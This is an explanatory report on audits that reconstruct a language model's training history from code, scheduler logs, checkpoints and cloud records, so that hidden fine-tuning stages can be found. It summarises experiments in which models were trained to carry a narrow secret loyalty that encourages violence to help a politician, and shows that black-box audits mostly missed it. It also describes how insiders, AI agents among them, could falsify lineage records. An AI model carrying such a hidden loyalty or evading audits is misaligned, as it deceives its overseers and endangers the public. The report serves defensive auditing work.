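# Reconstructing an AI model's training history from code, logs and compute records

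## What is a training history, and why would an auditor need to reconstruct one?

The training history of an AI model is the full sequence of training stages, data, code and starting weights that produced it. To reconstruct one, an auditor collects the code, experiment logs, saved copies of the model and records of hardware use that training left behind, works out which training must have taken place, and compares the result with the runs the developer has declared. This is a process audit because it examines how the developer made the model, whereas more familiar audits test how the finished model behaves. Even with a complete training history, an auditor would still not know what the model learned from its training.

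### How developers make a language model

A language model consists of weights, often many billions of numbers, which a fixed program combines with input text to predict what text comes next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a cluster of chips works through batches of text, measures how badly the model predicted each batch, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

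Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text but does not reliably behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the same weights on example conversations in which the assistant replies as the developer would like. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings may come from people, from a second model that imitates people's ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. Developers may repeat these later stages several times. "Fine-tuning" on its own means any further training of an already trained model, usually on far less data than pretraining used.

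For each stage, the developer chooses a data mixture, the proportions in which different datasets are fed to the model, and can change it partway through. The training software periodically saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training. A checkpoint often includes the internal state of the optimiser (the procedure that computes each change to the weights), so that a run can resume after a crash. Each stage after the first starts from weights that an earlier stage produced, so the checkpoints and training jobs form a chain, called the checkpoint lineage, from the released model back to its random initial weights. The released file doesn't list these stages, so an outsider normally has only the developer's word for what they were.

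### Secret loyalties and their possible authors

A developer's account may omit a training stage through carelessness. Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with, and one of the most serious reasons for it would be to hide a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, call a model secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Their examples of such an actor, called the principal, include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. The definition also requires intent, as Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* makes clear in its summary of the paper, so a slant that a model picked up by accident does not count.

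Researchers have studied backdoors, which are simpler than secret loyalties, since at least 2017. A backdoored model gives a predetermined response whenever a particular trigger appears in its input. A secret loyalty can be less specific about both the trigger and the response. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the fullest form, in which the attacker supplies only a goal and the model judges when to act and what would help the principal. Methods that search for a fixed trigger don't work on this form because it doesn't have one.

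Insiders who might hide a training stage range from junior engineers who handle data and weights every day to chief executives who can often override security controls, as Banerjee and Aarne (2026) note in *AI Integrity*. An engineer who acts alone also deceives the company, which then has good reason to help the auditor find the missing stage. A chief executive may control the declaration itself but would probably need help, and anyone recruited could become a witness. In a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, for example, the head of an AI company wonders whether he can install secret loyalties in its systems but lacks the technical expertise. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) adds foreign powers with advanced hacking skills, misaligned AI systems, and combinations of all these to the list of possible culprits.

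### Why testing the finished model may not be enough

Few people would reconstruct a training history to find a secret loyalty if behavioural tests reliably exposed one. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built secretly loyal models and tried to catch them with such tests.

Lamerton and Roger started from Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, at three sizes: 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They used supervised fine-tuning on about 60,000 synthetic conversations to try to make each model loyal to a specific politician, whom the paper does not name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model was meant to encourage violence or sabotage. Otherwise, it was meant to behave like a standard assistant. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow secret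 loyalty and place it between a fixed-trigger backdoor and a general secret loyalty.

The training worked. In new test conversations, the smallest, middle and largest models showed the loyalty in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0% of the cases where they should. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that lacked the activating condition, and in at most 1% of those where the user favoured a different politician. On ordinary chat, the models' predictions were almost the same as the original models', so everyday use would not have revealed the loyalty.

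Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by five methods. All were black-box, so the auditor could send text and read replies but could not look inside the model. The simplest was direct interrogation, in which the auditor asks the model whom it serves. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply, or of a private scratchpad, and the model continues from there. Base-model generation drops the chat format, in the hope that the loyalty will show without the assistant persona. In the fourth method, the model writes the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. The fifth used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with the model under test.

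An auditor's prior knowledge makes a large difference, so every method was tested at five levels of knowledge. The table gives the combined results for the first four methods. Each figure is the share of 150 replies confirmed by hand to reveal the loyalty.

| What the auditor knows | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2. Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
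| 3. As 2, plus the condition that activates this one | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4. As 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5. Both the condition and the principal | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

A zero here could still mean a true rate of up to about 2%. At level 4, roughly half the successes came from plain interrogation, which exposed the loyalty in 10%, 17% and 10% of attempts on the three models. Neither form of prefill worked on any model at that level.

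Petri, with 20 conversations per model and level, did little better. Its scores for the two larger trained models stayed close to those of their untrained counterparts through level 4. At level 5 it was told to play angry supporters of the politician, and hand-labelling found the loyalty in 40%, 50% and 40% of conversations. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its own conversations. A small model with no loyalty may go along with the user if the prompt is extreme enough.

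Knowing the principal's identity raised the results above zero, but an auditor without a suspect lacks that information. In principle, the auditor could try every plausible principal with every plausible activating condition. With 100 principals, 50 conditions and 20 Petri conversations for each pair, this would take 100,000 conversations, not counting comparison runs on untrained models. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of candidates prohibitively expensive.

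It is debatable how far the result generalizes, because the models are small by current standards, the samples are modest, and nobody examined the weights. Lamerton and Roger point to earlier work in which simple probes of a model's internal activity detected backdoors, and they think such white-box methods may succeed where theirs failed. In January 2026, Forethought guessed that black-box audits could "probably" catch a secret loyalty in the models of the day, but expected this to change as models became better at hiding secrets. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because one of Forethought's chief worries is a model that pursues its principal's interests all the time, which gives a tester a lot to notice, whereas the Qwen models behaved normally in nearly every conversation. The experiment supports the limited conclusion that a black-box audit that finds nothing is weak evidence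 against a narrow loyalty when the auditor has no suspect in mind.

### What the training data gave away

Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models in which the poisoned conversations that instilled the loyalty made up only 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the data. The rest was ordinary chat. All three models still acquired the loyalty, with activation rates of 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% respectively. On these models, the methods in the table exposed the loyalty in under 1% of attempts when given the principal's name.

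They then drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5. The prompt contained no hint of a loyalty or a politician. Of the conversations rated 5, five of seven were poisoned at the 12.5% fraction, three of five at 6.25%, and one of three at 3.125%.

These counts are too small to establish a rate. They also measure only precision, the share of alarms that were justified, and not how many poisoned conversations went undetected. A random sample of 100 conversations from the 12.5% mixture would contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones on average, so the five that received the top rating were probably a minority of the poisoned ones. This may not matter much for an audit because, as Lamerton and Roger observe, a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation.

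A more serious difficulty is that some training data can give a model a trait that people reading the data would not detect. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which models acquired a favourable attitude to the United Kingdom from training data, even though a filter had removed every overt reference to the country. A judge model given an exact description of the attack could not prevent it. Strategic loyalty is very different from a liking for a country, and it is not known whether the same mechanism could produce it.

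Lamerton and Roger also found the opposite case, in which a model learned a broader behaviour than its training data showed. One variant of the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on conversations that displayed loyalty to the one politician. In testing, it showed the same behaviour in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, most readily for those who resembled the first. (The automated judge tended to over-report here, so the true figure may be nearer 13.) An auditor could have had all of those training conversations, correctly dated and attributed, without learning from them that the loyalty would extend to other politicians.

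### Accuracy and completeness

The dataset monitor in this experiment received the data that had actually gone into the model. Real auditors may not have that advantage, because they receive the data that the developer hands over. If the poisoned conversations belong to a training stage that the developer didn't declare, even a perfect monitor would miss them because they wouldn't be in the data it checks.

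A process audit therefore has to test whether the declared runs happened as described (accuracy) and whether any other runs contributed to the model (completeness).

Suppose a developer declares three training stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Between the second and the third, an engineer ran a short fine-tuning job on tens of thousands of conversations and told nobody. An auditor who checks each declared stage separately finds that the logs of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning match the code and the data, and that the reinforcement learning used the prompts and scoring procedure the developer described. But the declaration omits the stage the auditor most needed to know about. Its only false statement, which is easy to miss, is that the reinforcement learning started from the weights that the declared fine-tuning produced.

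An auditor might be able to confirm that every stage began with exactly the weights the previous one ended with, and that the declared code and data turn each stage's starting weights into its final weights. The chain would then have no room for a fourth stage, so an accurate lineage would also be complete. To confirm this, the auditor needs trustworthy checkpoints wherever two stages meet and a check of every link, including the last one, between the audited model and the model that customers use.

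Without such a chain, completeness is the much harder claim to establish. An auditor can start checking a declared run from its dataset, configuration, log and date, but has no such starting point for an undeclared one. Finding that a random tenth of the declared runs are sound gives the auditor evidence about the other nine tenths, but not about runs missing from the list. To find those, the auditor has to start from records that exist whether or not a run was declared, such as the hours each chip was busy. This search covers only the machines the auditor knows about, and fine-tuning may barely show up in the records because it takes so little compute compared with pretraining.

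Forethought says that to close these gaps itself, a developer would need a tamper-proof record of all training data, a safeguard against anyone swapping the deployed model for another, and audits of the finished model. As of January 2026, Forethought suspected that the frontier companies had only the audits.

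## What records does a training run leave, and who could falsify them?

An engineer who secretly ran a short fine-tuning job would still leave traces in several systems, because a training run depends on software and machines that other people maintain. An auditor can compare these traces with the declaration. The usefulness of the comparison depends on how long each record lasts and whether a suspect could have changed it.

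### Ten kinds of record

Engineers write the training code and save each change to a version-control system such as Git, which keeps the earlier versions, each with an author's name and a date. They package the software the code needs in a container image, a file that lets every machine in the cluster start the same environment. To launch a run, an engineer submits a script to the cluster's scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs. The script comes with a run-time configuration, which lists the starting checkpoint, the datasets and settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights).

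During the run, an experiment tracker such as Weights & Biases plots the model's prediction error, or loss, along with other measurements. The data loader, which feeds batches to the model, saves its position in the data so a crashed run can resume where it stopped. The run writes checkpoints to storage, and the storage system can log every account that reads or writes a file. Meters measure the electricity the machines draw. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud provider sends an invoice.

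| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | Who controls it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version-control history | Which code existed and how it changed, but not whether any job ran it | Engineers and repository administrators | As long as the project |
| Run-time configuration | The settings, data and starting checkpoint that a job received | Whoever launches the job | As long as the run's output folder |
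| Container image | The software available to a job | The engineers who build it | Until someone clears out old images |
| Scheduler log | Which account held which chips and when, but not what they computed | Cluster administrators | Indefinitely in some systems, unless an administrator sets a limit |
| Experiment-tracker curves | How the loss moved, and where a run stopped or restarted | The research team, and the tracking company if it hosts the data | Until someone deletes the project |
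| Data-loader state | How far through the data a run had got at a given step | The research team | As long as the checkpoint saved with it |
| Checkpoint | The exact weights at one moment | The research team | Years for final versions, often much less for intermediate ones |
| Storage access log | Which account read or wrote a file, and when | Storage administrators | Often weeks, if anyone switched it on |
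| Cloud invoice | Which machines the developer paid for, and for how long | The cloud provider, with a copy at the developer | Several years, for tax and accounting |
| Power telemetry | When the machines were busy | The data-centre operator | Varies, and old readings may survive only as averages |

An audit may begin months after a run, so what an auditor finds can depend on the last column. Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, keeps individual job records unless an administrator sets an age at which to purge them, according to a copy of the manual page for *slurmdbd.conf*, its database settings file. Totals survive a purge, but they don't show which job used the time. By default, the purge does not archive the records it deletes, according to the official manual from SchedMD, Slurm's maker. Practice varies a good deal. In SchedMD's *Plans to introduce purging parameters for the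 database job_script_table* (2025), a support thread, an administrator at the Technical University of Denmark describes a policy of never purging job information. SchedMD's reply warns that stored job scripts take up a lot of space and that the same setting purges both the scripts and the job records, so a site that wants to save space might choose a shorter limit. An auditor would most like to read the scripts, because they contain the commands each job was given.

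Storage access logs are easier to lose. According to Google's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, most logs of data access are off by default because they can grow large. Once a customer switches them on, Google Cloud keeps them for 30 days unless the customer picks another period, which can be from 1 to 3,650 days according to *Best practices for Cloud Audit Logs*. Google keeps logs of administrative actions, such as creating a virtual machine, for 400 days, and the customer can neither change that period nor delete the log, according to the security company Cado Security.

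Losing training records does more damage than losing an ordinary program's build log. A programmer can rebuild the program to get a new log, but two training runs with the same inputs may end in slightly different weights. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the original record is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced. This is slightly overstated, since an auditor with saved checkpoints may be able to re-run short stretches of training between them, but doing so cannot recover a deleted scheduler log.

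### Joining the records into a lineage graph

Each record covers only part of a run. A commit (a saved change to the code) shows that a piece of code existed, and a scheduler entry shows that some account held 512 chips for a week. The auditor connects these records in a lineage graph. Its nodes are artefacts, mainly datasets and checkpoints, and its edges are the jobs that turned some artefacts into others. A job that combines two checkpoints needs an edge with two starting points.

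The auditor builds the graph by looking for values that appear in more than one record: a job number, a commit identifier, an account name, a time, or a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). File names are less reliable because different files can have the same name at different times. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) says each edge should include identifiers for the datasets, commit and container image; the settings and random seeds; the chip type; the start and end times; and hashes of the logs and the resulting model. Software can do some of this matching. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) mentions MLflow2PROV, which extracts lineage from common machine-learning tools, but cautions against using a language model to fill gaps in the records because the model may invent a plausible link.

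In the earlier example, the developer declares that pretraining produced checkpoint P, supervised fine-tuning produced S, and reinforcement learning produced R, the model under audit. The training software computed the hash of each file it loaded or saved, and the auditor compares these hashes with the declaration.

| Job | Declared starting point | Checkpoint loaded, by hash | Checkpoint saved |
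|---|---|---|---|
| 101, pretraining | Random weights | None | P |
| 117, supervised fine-tuning | P | P | S |
| 131, reinforcement learning | S | X | R |

Job 131 loaded a checkpoint, X, that the declaration doesn't mention. The auditor finds X in storage, but no recorded job produced it. In the graph, X has an edge to R but no incoming edges.

This could be innocent. Engineers often convert a checkpoint to another file format, which changes the hash but leaves the weights the same, apart from rounding. The auditor can load X and S and compare their weights. X could also be an average of several checkpoints, which the auditor can recompute. Or a declared job may have made X, and its record may have passed the scheduler's age limit, in which case the records of other jobs from the same weeks should be missing too.

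If none of these explanations fits, the auditor compares the timestamps. Suppose job 117 saved S at 14:00 on 3 March, and X appeared in storage at 02:00 on 5 March. If X descends from S, the missing work took place in those 36 hours. The storage log, if it still exists, shows which account wrote X and which files that account read beforehand. The auditor then looks closely at any job the account ran in that window. If the scheduler lists none, X may have come from a machine it doesn't manage, and the auditor has to search other clusters and cloud accounts.

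This analysis depends on job 131 having recorded the true hash of the file it loaded. If the job had logged the hash of S instead, the graph would have looked complete.

### What a published history looks like

The Allen Institute for AI's first Olmo release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included the training code, more than 500 intermediate checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart, all the measurements sent to Weights & Biases, and tools for finding which data the model saw at each step. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) extended this to the full "model flow", with checkpoints, data mixtures, code and training logs for each stage from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

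The team also described how it trained the 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining ran for about nine and a half days on 512 chips and then 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. The team then did two further runs in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens and 512 chips, and merged the results into one set of weights. It next trained the model on long documents and then did supervised fine-tuning, trying four learning rates at once on 256 chips each. This was followed by preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and then about five days of reinforcement learning. After releasing the model, the team continued the best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

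A graph of this history would have branches that rejoin through merges, trial runs that lead nowhere, and several scheduler jobs for one declared run. If a graph showed exactly one job per stage, an auditor might reasonably ask whether failed runs had been left out. Merging changes the weights but uses no training data and little compute, so a search for training jobs would miss it. One remedy is to keep separate records of such steps. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a project that further trained DeepSeek-V4 models, writes a manifest for every stage, including file conversion, and keeps one copy beside the files and another in a central registry.

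Other open projects publish similar material. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies checkpoints, settings and data mixtures for every major stage, and *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a grading scheme for open models, requires intermediate checkpoints and log files for its top class. With such a release, outsiders can do a lot to test whether the declared runs are described accurately. But the artefacts listed for Olmo 3 include no scheduler records, storage access logs or invoices, so outsiders still rely on the developer's account of whether there were other runs.

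### How to make later changes visible

Most of the records in the first table are ordinary files that anyone with the right permissions can edit. A survey of the field, *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), finds a shift from such editable logs to records that expose any later change. The methods for making these records build on one another.

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte number, called its hash. Changing a single weight in a checkpoint gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore commit to a checkpoint without revealing it by giving its hash to an outsider. If the developer later hands over an altered version, the outsider can compute that file's hash and see that the hashes don't match.

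A hash chain protects the order of a log as well as its content. Each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h₁ = H(r₁), and then hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here H is the hash function, rₙ is the nth record, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone alters or deletes the third record, h₃ and every hash after it change. That person could quickly recompute the rest of the chain, so a chain kept only on the developer's own servers gives weak protection. The protection becomes strong when an outsider holds a recent hash, because the rewritten chain would no longer match it.

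With a long chain, checking one record means working through many others. A Merkle tree avoids this. For four checkpoints with hashes a, b, c and d, the developer hashes a and b together, hashes c and d together, and then hashes the two results to get a single root, which it deposits. To prove later that the third checkpoint was in the set, the developer supplies the checkpoint file, hash d, and the combined hash of a and b. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the deposited one. The number of extra hashes grows very slowly with the size of the tree. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that the main pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took 1,413,814 steps. In a tree with one record per step, proving that a record was included would take 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

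To sign a checkpoint, someone combines its hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that someone with the secret key signed exactly those weights. Banerjee and Aarne favour signing checkpoints and checking the signatures at each stage of development to defend against a model swap, in which an attacker separately trains a poisoned model and replaces the legitimate one with it. A signature does not show who used the key or when.

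Hashes and signatures expose tampering but don't stop anyone from destroying the evidence. Write-once storage prevents this, as long as the medium or system lets users add and read files but not change or delete them. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, together with copies in distant places and regular re-hashing. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation applied to the data, and recording which model wrote any AI-generated text.

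Their most demanding proposal is to store a snapshot at every training step. It might contain the weights before and after the update, the gradients (the calculated directions of change), the optimiser's state, the settings, the loss, the random seeds and the batch of data. They expect "major storage bottlenecks" but give no figure. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards, allows an estimate. At two bytes per weight, one copy of the model takes 14 gigabytes, so a copy after each of its 1.4 million steps would take about 20 petabytes (20 million gigabytes). A checkpoint from which training can resume often needs about 12 bytes per weight, which would bring the total to roughly 119 petabytes.

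Saving such a checkpoint every 1,000 steps instead would take about 119 terabytes, a thousandth as much. Hashes of the checkpoints at every step would fit into 45 megabytes, although computing them would slow the run. An auditor who has only the hash for a step can't recover the weights from it, but might be able to recreate them by rerunning the training from the last checkpoint saved before that step, then check whether the hashes match.

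### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment fixes a record but does not make it true. If job 131 had logged S as its starting point when it really loaded X, the false log would still match its hash. *AcroMELD* (2026), a project on recovering PDF forms, ties every checkpoint to hashes of its data, settings and code, and states that this doesn't make an experiment correct. It only keeps a mismatch between a reported checkpoint and its registered data and code from going unnoticed.

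A commitment also doesn't guarantee that the records are complete. A hash chain reveals if someone deletes an entry after the deposit, but if the job that produced X was never logged, every hash would still be valid.

Timing affects how much a commitment proves. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests putting the hashes of training datasets in an append-only public log before training begins, so that nobody can revise the list afterwards. A developer that deposits its hashes only when an audit is announced has had time to revise its records first. Even an early deposit doesn't cover changes that engineers make during the run. *SciCheck* (2026) points out that earlier ledgers for scientific computing assume a task is fully specified before it starts, which training is not. It therefore adds a commitment to a checkpoint after each pass through the data.

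The surest way to get an entry for every job is to have the training platform write the log instead of the engineers. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform built to do this. It produces an AI bill of materials for each model, modelled on the bills of materials that list the components of ordinary software. Developers usually write a model's documentation themselves, and readers have to trust it.

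An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings, but no code. The platform downloads the files, trains the model in an isolated container, and records the software environment during the run. It then computes SHA-256 hashes of the inputs and outputs and writes them into a signed statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps in making software. It then generates and signs the bill of materials. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the signatures, or submit a file to see whether it matches its recorded hash.

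Producing the bill took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is 3% of the shortest job and under 0.2% of the longest. The overhead was negligible for these jobs, as Vandendriessche and colleagues say. They lengthened the jobs by training on the same data more times, which leaves the files to be hashed about the same size, and they used one computer with a consumer graphics card. The timings therefore don't show how long hashing would take for checkpoints of many gigabytes.

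The platform's restrictions are a greater obstacle than its speed. It handles only pre-approved classification and regression tasks, because an engineer who could run any code might falsify the record. But engineers at a frontier developer write new training code all the time. The platform also accepts a poisoned dataset if its format is valid, and a stolen signing key would undo its guarantees. Each bill covers one training job. Vandendriessche and colleagues leave linking the bills into a full lineage to future work, so the prototype could not yet have detected that X has no parent. They imagine a public body, such as a consumer protection agency, backing the service, since a developer that ran it would have its own staff holding the signing key.

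### One insider, a team or the leadership

This example assumes that a developer rents its cluster. The research team controls six of the ten records in the first table: the code history, configurations, container images, tracker curves, data-loader states and checkpoints. A separate infrastructure group runs the scheduler and the storage logs, and the cloud provider holds the invoices and power readings. The table below counts what each suspect would need to make all ten records agree with a false declaration. The counts are derived from these assumptions, not measured.

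| Suspect | People inside the company | Records within reach | Records out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 1, or 2 where a colleague must approve access | 6 | 4, held by two other groups |
| A team that includes an infrastructure administrator | At least 2 | 8 | 2, held by the provider |
| The leadership | Probably at least 3: a leader, an engineer and an administrator | 8, and the declaration itself | 2, held by the provider |

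These are upper limits on the work a suspect would have to do, because they only have to deal with records that would contradict the declaration, and some of those may have expired or be too coarse to show a small job. However, an auditor needs to find only one contradiction in the records that remain.

Controls inside the company work best against an engineer acting alone. Banerjee and Aarne propose that several people should have to authorise any change to a dataset and any release of a model, and that someone independent should check that the released model matches the approved checkpoint. In a post on securing frontier models, Anthropic recommended a similar rule for every system involved in training. Nobody would have standing access, and anyone who needed access would have to ask a coworker to grant it for a limited period. The engineer would then have to deceive or recruit a colleague.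 Banerjee and Aarne concede that many such measures slow people down, which keeps companies from adopting them.

Anthropic also plans to monitor its staff and AI systems more closely. The October 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets a target of January 1, 2027 for central records of all its critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of manipulation by insiders. The company counts AI models among those insiders, and an AI agent with an engineer's permissions would fit the first row of the table. Central records would make it harder for an engineer to alter every trace and easier for an auditor to link the traces, but they would also give whoever administers them a great deal of power over the evidence.

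A team that includes an administrator can approve its own requests and access the scheduler and storage logs. Hashes help against such a team if a different group holds them. The leadership still has good reason to assist the auditor.

When the leadership is the suspect, an auditor can't rely on anyone inside the company to keep the records independently. A chief executive who can override the approval rules can also shorten how long the company keeps its logs, and staff may comply without knowing why. If the company owns its data centre, the leadership also controls the power readings and no provider invoices the company for the machines, so the utility's meter may be the only one of these records outside the leadership's control. Chips that kept their own logs could add another. If the company rents its machines, the auditor has to get invoices directly from the provider and hold hashes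 that the developer deposited before anyone knew which runs would be investigated.

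## Which companies, clusters and cloud accounts must the audit cover?

The audit boundary is the set of companies, clusters, cloud accounts and storage that an audit covers. If an undeclared training stage ran outside that boundary, the checkpoint it produced may be the only evidence of that stage the auditor sees. An auditor can request invoices only from cloud providers it knows about. Frontier developers now use so many machines, many of them owned by other companies, that deciding where to draw the boundary requires a separate investigation.

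### Where training could take place

Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over a decade on computing from six partners, according to a confidential prospectus seen by Reuters and reported in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply cloud services, Broadcom is involved in equipment leases, and xAI and AMD provide further capacity, so records of these arrangements are spread across all six companies. Anthropic also told investors that it is moving from a cloud-only model towards dedicated data centres and chips it leases directly.

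A data centre's owner, its tenant and the company that runs jobs there may be different companies. In 2025 OpenAI learned that lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. OpenAI and SoftBank agreed that SoftBank's side would build and own a campus in Milam County, Texas, while OpenAI controlled the design, including how the chips are grouped and connected. An auditor who worked from OpenAI's property register could miss such sites.

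The audit should also cover machines that serve customers, because they already hold the model's weights and may have spare capacity when demand is low. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude*. It planned to use the chips mainly to serve customers, and the mix of chip types made the site inefficient for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The site could still handle a short fine-tuning job, though there is no sign that anyone has used it for one.

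| Where training could run | Who outside the developer might confirm it | Why the developer's list might omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Owned cluster | The electricity supplier | Small test clusters may not reach the central inventory |
| Leased data centre | The landlord | Another company may have signed the lease |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | A team may have opened the account itself |
| Inference fleet (machines that serve customers) | The landlord or cloud provider | The list may cover only training machines |
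| Affiliate | The affiliate's own cloud providers | The affiliate keeps separate books |
| Contractor | The contractor's cloud provider | The contract may mention only data or testing |
| Research partner | The university's computing centre | The machines may be free, so nobody sends an invoice |
| Employee's personal account | The cloud provider, if it may disclose the account | The developer never receives a bill |

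### How financial auditors draw the line

Financial auditors also have to decide whose records belong in the accounts they check, and they start with control. A parent company must usually combine its accounts with those of every company it controls, which is called consolidation. Otherwise it could hide its debts by moving them into a subsidiary. A company often controls another by holding most of the votes, but a contract can also give it control.

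For a process audit, a developer controls a machine if it can start jobs on it or read its storage. A developer that leases a whole data centre has this control even though someone else owns the building, so the auditor should treat every chip there as the developer's own. Control over a building's design, as at Milam County, doesn't show who can submit jobs, so the auditor would have to find that out.

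Some people and companies are outside the developer's control but close enough to do it favours. Accountants call them related parties, such as large shareholders, senior managers and businesses those managers own. Auditors examine dealings between related parties closely because neither side may want to expose a dishonest deal. In a process audit, a related party might be a chip-rental firm owned by one of the developer's executives, or a university laboratory whose head also works for the developer.

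Auditors can check a company's bank deposits with the bank instead of relying on the company's word. *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, sets out the procedure. The auditor chooses what to confirm, sends the request to the bank and receives the reply from the bank. The company handles neither message, so it has less opportunity to alter them.

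A cloud provider could confirm the developer's computing use in much the same way. The auditor would ask it for a usage statement listing the accounts held by the developer and its affiliates, with the type and number of chips each account used and the hours it used them. A spreadsheet the developer downloaded from the provider's website would be much weaker evidence, because the developer could edit it. If the provider won't provide a statement, the auditor could view the usage records on the provider's website. The PCAOB accepts a similar check for bank balances.

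When auditors send a bank a "blank form" request, the bank fills in the balance itself instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a figure the company supplied. The PCAOB notes that this may produce more reliable evidence but fewer replies. A blank form also gives a cloud provider a reason to mention an account that the developer left out. A request that asks for a reply only if something is wrong gives much less evidence, because silence could mean that nobody read the letter.

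The PCAOB says auditors should also consider asking a bank about credit lines and guarantees. The equivalent questions for a cloud provider would cover reserved capacity, free research credits and accounts that a reseller opened for the developer. The auditor should ask for metered hours as well as invoices. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft commit it to minimum payments "regardless of usage", as KSL reported, so its total payments may reveal little about how many chips were in use.

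Some cloud providers have an interest in what the audit finds. Microsoft supplies a substantial part of OpenAI's financing and computing, and disclosed a 27% stake in its for-profit arm in October 2025, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a 'risk factor' in its business*. The two companies also compete for customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, suppliers and competitors. Such a provider might want to keep a scandal quiet to protect its investment, or might welcome one because it would hurt a competitor.

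The PCAOB tells auditors to weigh this kind of bias when they choose whom to ask. The bias matters little if the suspect is one engineer, who is unlikely to influence a cloud provider's billing department. If the suspect is the leadership, the auditor should check the provider's statement against other evidence, such as power readings.

### What the law settles

California, New York and Illinois define developers and affiliates in their frontier-AI laws. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect a year later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)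 reports that the Illinois definitions closely follow those in the other two laws.

The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, however small. It defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another person, directly or through intermediaries.

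Under this definition, the developer's parent, its subsidiaries and any other companies under the same parent are clearly affiliates. Shareholders without control and independent contractors are not. It is less clear whether a contractor who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer too. The law counts the original training toward the model's total computing, but whether someone is a frontier developer also depends on how much computing that person used.

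The bill from the New York State Senate (2026) uses the term "affiliate" only to decide which developers are "large" and have extra duties, namely those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in a year. Calling a company an affiliate therefore doesn't bring its machines into an audit. The bill also exempts New York's accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models, so it won't help an auditor obtain records from a research partner there.

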